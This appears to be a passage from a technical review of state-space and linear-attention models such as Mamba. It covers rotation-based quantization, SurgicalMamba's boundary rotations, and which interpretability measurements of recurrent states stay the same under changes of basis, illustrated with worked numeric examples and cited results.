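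Moving the shared part of per-channel decays had almost no effect. Tumma and colleagues take the slowest decay in each head as the shared part. In Kimi Linear, its logarithm is only 0.6% of the mean log-decay, so the slowest channel in a typical head forgets at less than a hundredth of the mean rate. Such a head is far from being a single decay block, though its other channels could still have decays similar to one another.

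### Earlier rotations stopped short of the recurrence

Before LinQuant, rotation-based quantization of Mamba models mostly used methods carried over from transformers. These methods rotate the residual stream or the inputs of linear projections, which works the same way regardless of the recurrence between the projections.

MambaQuant, from 2025, goes a step further. As Tumma and colleagues describe it, it also rotates the multiplication that reads the output from the states, after the recurrence has already computed them. A rotation there can cancel within the readout:

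C_t h_t = (C_t Q)(Q⁻¹ h_t).

The state passed to the next token stays in its native coordinates, as the original Mamba's distinct decay rates require. Quamba2, another 2025 method, rotates the projections.

MambaQuant therefore rotates the readout but not the memory. Anyone inspecting numbers from a quantized model should check whether they recorded the readout or the memory.

### A rotation that is meant to change the output

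*SurgicalMamba* (Oh and Sun, 2026) rotates the carried state for a different reason. Its model identifies the current phase of an operation from video. Similar views recur throughout an operation, and Mamba-2 writes similar frames in similar directions, so later frames overlap with earlier ones in the state.

SurgicalMamba divides the video into chunks of 64 frames. At the end of each chunk, small networks use the chunk's average output to choose up to 16 planes and an angle setting for each. These determine a matrix S with Sᵀ = −S, and the formula

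Z = (I − S/2)⁻¹ (I + S/2)

always turns such a matrix into a rotation. The model multiplies the state by Z before passing it to the next chunk, but leaves the write and read vectors alone.

Suppose the same scene appears in two consecutive chunks and adds (1, 0) to the state each time. Ignoring decay, the state would normally be (2, 0), and no query could separate the two occurrences. Rotating the state by 90 degrees between the two writes turns the first into (0, 1), so the state ends up as (1, 1). The read vector (1, 0) now returns only the second occurrence, and (0, 1) returns only the first.

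A transformation that left the model's function unchanged would also rotate the vectors that read the old content, so the first occurrence would be retrieved as before. Without this compensation, the weight between a write and a read in the next chunk changes from aB_sᵀC_t to aB_sᵀZC_t, where a is the accumulated decay. The rotation is therefore an extra computation that changes the model's function.

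The design relies on the scalar decay, which commutes with every rotation. With per-channel decays, a rotation could move an old memory from a slow channel into a fast one.

Oh and Sun point out that if Z were the same at every boundary, one could absorb it into the write and read vectors as a kind of position encoding. Absorbing a rotation that depends on the content would require a basis that changes with the input, which has the drawbacks described earlier.

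The boundary rotations don't make the native axes special. Rotating the whole head by a fixed Q turns Z into QᵀZQ, which the network that chooses the planes can produce if its last layer is linear. But a coordinate corresponds to different stored content before and after a boundary, so comparing its values requires undoing the rotations in between.

Oh and Sun tested the rotation by adding and removing it on Cholec80, a set of 80 gallbladder operations, 40 of them used for testing. The scores measure the overlap between predicted and true phases:

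| Model | Overlap (Jaccard index) |
|---|---|
| Plain Mamba-2 | 77.7% |
| Plain Mamba-2 with the rotation | 79.2% |
| SurgicalMamba without the rotation | 80.7% |
| Full SurgicalMamba | 82.7% |

The gains of 1.5 and 2 points are small next to the standard deviation of about 12 points between videos. A synthetic recall task gives stronger evidence. With 16 state coordinates, adding the rotation to Mamba-2 raised accuracy by up to 27.8 percentage points, but it made no difference where accuracy was already near its maximum. The rotation increased the parameter count by 1 to 4.5%. Neither test includes a fixed rotation at every boundary, so neither shows how much of the gain depends on choosing the rotation from the content.

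### Which rotations cost time, and which are impossible

The overhead of rotating a state without changing the outputs depends on what surrounds the recurrence. The timings below, from Tumma and colleagues, compare 8-bit code with and without the rotation.

| Rotation | Where it can go | Extra time in the recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and queries, no decay or one per head, linear projections | into the projection weights | none |
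| Keys and queries, no decay or one per head, with convolution and SiLU | after SiLU, at run time | at most 3%, not counting the rotation of the inputs |
| Values, state stored in rotated axes | before the recurrence, undone before the gate or normalization | usually under 3% with no decay or one per head, not counting the rotations outside it |
| Values, state stored in native axes | also undone inside every chunk | 28 to 197% |
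| Keys and queries, one decay per key channel | inside each chunk only | 1 to 44% |
| Carried state, across key channels with different decays | nowhere | not possible as a free transformation |

Rotating the inputs need not add noticeable time. In the SSDi8 test, the code rotated keys and queries during a pass over the data that it already needed, and prompt processing time did not change. Hadamard rotations suit this because a fast algorithm can compute them using only additions and subtractions, apart from one overall scale. A learned rotation usually requires a full matrix multiplication. In Bento and Seabra's transformers, the learned rotation that could not be merged into the weights added 3.2 to 5.1% to the time of each feed-forward block, even after they restricted it to groups of 64 coordinates.

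Rescaling takes even less compute, because the code can fold it into the scales it already uses for rounding. For a layer with distinct per-channel decays and no erasure, it is also the only one of these changes that can reduce the carried state's rounding error along the key axis.

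## What to report when the basis is free

Suppose a decay block with two coordinates receives the write vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1) equally often, and the model reads it equally often with (1, 1) and (1, −1). The two averages that BASS uses, the write covariance W_c (of B_t B_tᵀ) and the read covariance W_o (of C_t C_tᵀ), are then

W_c = diag(4, 1),  W_o = diag(1, 1),

where diag lists the diagonal entries of a matrix with zeros elsewhere. The model seems to write mainly along the first axis.

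The commuting rule allows us to halve the first coordinate of the state. The first entry of every write vector then halves too, and the first entry of every read vector doubles. The writes become (1, 1) and (1, −1), the reads become (2, 1) and (2, −1), and

W_c = diag(1, 1),  W_o = diag(4, 1).

A "most read" direction has replaced the "most written" direction. The outputs are unchanged because each read vector still has a dot product of 3 with one write vector and 1 with the other.

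The product W_cW_o is diag(4, 1) in both bases. In general, a change of basis M turns W_c into MW_cMᵀ and W_o into M⁻ᵀW_oM⁻¹. Their product becomes M(W_cW_o)M⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues, here 4 and 1.

A rotation changes less than rescaling does. Rotating the original axes by 45 degrees gives both coordinates an average squared write of 2.5, so neither axis stands out. But W_c still has the eigenvalues 4 and 1, and the most written direction lies halfway between the new axes.

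### Sorting the measurements

The table applies the same check to other common measurements on the key axis. With several decay blocks, each map acts within the blocks.

| Measurement | After a rotation | After rescaling the axes | After any invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products C_tᵀB_s, and the matrix of weights between tokens with the decays included | same | same | same |
| Exact rank of the state | same | same | same |
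| Total output of each decay block | same | same | same |
| Eigenvalues of W_cW_o | same | same | same |
| Accuracy of the best linear classifier on the state | same | same | same |
| Norms, distances and cosines | same | can change | can change |
| Singular values of the state | same | can change | can change |
| One coordinate's contribution to the output | can change | same | can change |
| One coordinate's value, variance or sparsity (share of values below a fixed threshold) | can change | can change | can change |

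Which column applies depends on the model. Mamba-2's recurrence allows any invertible map, so only the first five rows describe it independently of the axes. Gated linear attention with separate decays allows only rescaling, so each key channel's contribution is well defined, but the cosine between two states is not. Tumma and colleagues show that erasure in Gated DeltaNet rules out rescaling but still allows rotation under a scalar decay. Cosines and singular values therefore have a fixed meaning in its recurrence, but individual coordinates do not.

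In the example, the cosine between the two write vectors is 0.6 in the original basis and 0 after rescaling. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, face the same problem with keys in transformers and propose a distance that weights differences between keys by how the model reads them. For write vectors b_1 and b_2, the squared distance would be

(b_1 − b_2)ᵀ W_o (b_1 − b_2).

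This is the average squared change in the weight a read vector gives to a write when b_2 replaces b_1. It equals 4 in both bases. Using W_o the same way in the cosine formula gives 0.6 in both.

Where rescaling is free, a cosine close to 1 doesn't show that two states hold nearly the same information. *Lost in State Space* (Wagh and Singh, 2026) reports an average cosine of 0.9999 between a 130-million-parameter Mamba model's representations of different sentences. The vectors (1, 0.007) and (1, −0.007) have this cosine, but shrinking the first axis a hundredfold lowers it to about 0.34.

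Wagh and Singh also found that classifiers trained on the raw final state always predicted the most common class. The best possible linear classifier is equally accurate in every basis, but training might not find it, especially with a penalty on large weights, which small coordinates need in order to affect the prediction. Whitening the states first, which gives every direction the same variance, would remove this dependence on scale.

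The effective rank of a state also depends on units. It is 1 when all the state's energy is in one direction, and rises as the energy spreads. Shang and colleagues report a median of 1.16 to 1.33 for heads in trained Mamba-2 models. A state with 90% of its energy in one direction and 10% in another has an effective rank of 1.22. Shrinking the state to a third of its length along the larger direction raises this to 2, but the outputs stay the same if the read vectors triple along that direction. Energy is also a poor guide to what a state does in these models, because the output's energy spreads over roughly ten times as many directions.

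### Describing a memory by what it returns

The exact rank of the state does not change under any change of basis, but it is rarely informative, because even a tiny write in a new direction raises it. Ignoring small singular values would make the rank depend on the state's units again.

Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size*, avoid this by measuring the weights between tokens. For each position in a text, they take the matrix of weights linking all earlier inputs to the outputs from that position on. In a linear system whose weights don't depend on the input, the rank of this matrix is the smallest state size that could produce the same outputs.

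If the two writes in the example come first and the two reads follow, without decay, the matrix is

| | first write | second write |
|---|---|---|
| first read | 3 | 1 |
| second read | 1 | 3 |

The matrix has singular values 4 and 2 in any basis for the state, because its rows and columns stand for tokens. One version of the effective state size divides the singular values by their sum and takes the exponential of the entropy of these shares. Here the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, which gives 1.89 out of a possible 2.

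In a selective model, the effective state size is only a lower bound on the state size the model needs, because the smallest recurrence that fits one text might depend on later tokens. Parnichkun and colleagues still found that effective state size correlates with accuracy on several recall tasks.

One can find out what a state contains by asking what it would return for each possible query. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, using a Mamba layer stripped of its gates and nonlinear functions. They trained it on texts that list key-value pairs and then repeat some of the keys, for which the model must return the matching values.

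They had worked out one set of weights that solves the task, but didn't expect a trained model to have those exact weights. A rotation in one weight matrix can be cancelled by the opposite rotation in the next, so many different weights do the same job. They therefore multiplied the matrices along each path through the layer. One product gives the match between the current token and an earlier one, and the other gives what an earlier token contributes to the output. In the trained model, as they predicted from their solution, the first product was close to zero except where the current token is compared with a stored key, and the second was close to zero except where a stored value is passed on.

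The hidden state itself looked random, but Koren and colleagues obtained a readable table of the stored keys and values by multiplying the state on one side by the read vectors of every token in the vocabulary and on the other by the output weights. They require only that such evidence be unchanged by rotations, but this table is unchanged by any invertible map M of the key axis, because M cancels between the state and the read vectors.

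A full Mamba layer applies a nonlinear function in computing read vectors, so no single matrix maps tokens to read vectors. One could instead run candidate tokens through the layer, collect their read vectors and apply these to the saved state.

### Contributions of single coordinates in Mamba

In the original Mamba, a channel's output is the sum of C_i h_i over its state coordinates, plus a skip term, all multiplied by a gate. If the decays differ, the coordinates can only be rescaled, which leaves each C_i h_i unchanged, so a report can go into more detail and give each coordinate's contribution.

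Bhattacharya (2026), in *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, calculates these contributions for trained models. Writing m_i for the contribution of coordinate i at one step, he sums the products m_i m_j over a stretch of text:

G_ij = sum over steps of m_i m_j.

The squared error from removing any set of coordinates is then the sum of the entries G_ij with both i and j in the set. For the earlier pair of coordinates that always contribute 3 and −3, each diagonal entry grows by 9 at each step. Each off-diagonal entry, which the GHOST score of Menezes and Kyrillidis leaves out, falls by 9, so the four entries sum to zero. In 4,464 comparisons, Bhattacharya's predictions typically agreed with the error measured inside the running layer to about one part in a million.

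These measurements show that a coordinate's importance depends on the text. Bhattacharya kept half the coordinates, choosing them either once from other texts or anew for each 1,024-token passage. In each model's most affected layer, choosing anew cut the output error to between 44% and 57% of the error with a fixed choice. Changes in the write vectors explain most of this difference. In the most affected layers of the smallest Mamba model, the typical ratio of the two errors was 0.70. Replacing every write vector with the average one raised it to 0.96, while replacing the step sizes with their average raised it only to 0.72.

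He chose the coordinates using the same passage he tested on, so these ratios show the most such a selection might gain. When he chose coordinates from the first half of a passage and tested the model on the second half, only 18 to 26% of the improvement in perplexity remained. Anyone who reports that a coordinate carries most of a channel's output should therefore say which texts they measured it on.

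When state dimensions share a decay rate, their individual contributions depend on an arbitrary choice of basis. In the earlier example, one rotation changed contributions of 3 and 2 into 5.72 and −0.72. Rotation also changes the matrix G. Only the sum of its entries over the whole block stays the same, because that sum is the energy of the block's total output. A Mamba-2 head is a single block, so its 128 contributions to an output channel give only one number that doesn't depend on the basis, which is their sum, the output itself.

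Bhattacharya applies the same measures to Mamba-2 but points out that the normalization after the recurrence also prevents an exact calculation of the final error.

The harm from removing one coordinate also depends on the axes. Kim proves a general result about products of two matrices that applies to the read and write weights of a time-invariant decay block. If all m coordinates of the block are needed, deleting one can change the product of these weights by any amount at or above the product's smallest singular value, depending on the basis.

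The same caution applies to nearly equal decays in Mamba. Coordinates 15 and 16 start with almost identical decay curves, so reporting their joint contribution would be safer than interpreting how it divides between them.

### Canonical bases are conventions

One can still choose axes by a fixed rule, such as using the state's singular vectors, which order its directions by energy. But singular vectors depend on lengths, so a free rescaling can change the chosen directions.

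Balanced coordinates avoid this problem by making W_c and W_o the same diagonal matrix. In the example, dividing the first coordinate by √2 turns both into diag(2, 1). Multiplying the first coordinate of the rescaled basis by √2 gives the same coordinates. The entries 2 and 1 are the square roots of the eigenvalues of W_cW_o.

Such a rule makes results comparable, but it doesn't find separate pieces of content. Suppose the model writes (2, 1) when a quotation begins and (2, −1) when a question begins. The first balanced coordinate then records what the two writes have in common and the second records how they differ, so neither coordinate represents quotations or questions alone.

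Kim balances paired weight matrices by giving them the same scale before ranking parts of a transformer by their gradients. Equivalent versions of a model then led to the same pruning decisions in every test. This shows that the ranking no longer depends on the scaling, but not that it identifies the parts that matter most.

If two of the balanced values are equal, any rotation of their coordinates is also balanced, just as equal decays allow rotations within a block. If they are nearly equal, a small change in the data can rotate the axes by a large angle. For example, adding off-diagonal entries of 0.01 rotates the eigenvectors of diag(4, 1) by only 0.2 degrees, but those of diag(1, 0.99) by 32 degrees.

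Trained Mamba-2 models show this instability. When Shang and colleagues estimated the balanced directions from different samples of text, individual directions turned by up to 90 degrees. The subspace of the 64 leading directions was more stable, with an overlap of 0.76 to 0.91 between samples. An overlap of 1 means the subspaces are identical, and random subspaces would give 0.50. For the 32 leading directions, the overlap was 0.67 to 0.88, compared with 0.25 for random subspaces.

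The sizes of the values were more stable than the directions. In one layer, the three largest were 6.21, 0.24 and 0.075 with one sample and 5.83, 0.22 and 0.072 with another. One can therefore report how quickly the values fall off, and with some caution the leading subspace, but not the meaning of the twentieth balanced direction. (The overlaps themselves depend on lengths, so they describe the state in the units of the model's code.)

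### Which transformations must a claim survive?

Yao and colleagues argue that a claim about a direction is incomplete unless the researcher specifies which transformations count as mere changes of description. The researcher should also report where in the network the direction lies, how they found it and what property it is supposed to have.

They argue that the architecture sets a minimum standard for what to report. If two sets of weights compute the same function but give a quantity different values, that quantity isn't a property of the function. Their example is KeyDiff, a method that saves memory in transformers by discarding keys according to their cosine similarity. Equivalent versions of one model can have different cosine similarities between keys, so KeyDiff can discard different tokens in each.

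The result for rotary positions matches the one for decay blocks, because pairs of key channels can be mixed only if they rotate at the same frequency.

By the same reasoning, a vector added to the hidden state to change the model's behaviour transforms like a write vector, whereas the weights of a linear classifier transform like a read vector. Their dot product is the same in every basis, but their cosine is preserved only if the free transformations preserve angles, as rotations and uniform rescaling do.

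One objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, and the geometry of those weights is a fact about the trained model. Yao and colleagues accept this but reply that a researcher who wants to draw a more general conclusion must show that the same geometry appears with other random seeds and in other training runs.

Another reply, which fits their framework, is that the surrounding layer can fix axes the recurrence leaves free. In Mamba-2, SiLU rules out every change of basis on the key axis except renumbering, so no rotated version exists in the same weight format. A claim about what native coordinate 17 responds to therefore meets their minimum, as long as it doesn't depend on the coordinate being numbered 17. The axis may be worth reading for the same reason a neuron after an activation function may be. In the scalar-gated version of gated linear attention with linear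 keys, the weights can absorb any invertible map, so the same claim would fail.

Yao and colleagues judge the strength of a claim by the largest set of transformations under which it remains true. By that standard, a claim about a native Mamba-2 coordinate is weak, because it describes how the layer computes its writes and reads, not what every state with the same outputs must contain. Inserting a rotation after SiLU leaves the outputs unchanged, but coordinate 17 of the new state holds a mixture of the old coordinates. A report on coordinate 17 should therefore specify that it refers to the native axes. To compare that coordinate with another training run, one would first have to find the matching coordinate there, if one exists.
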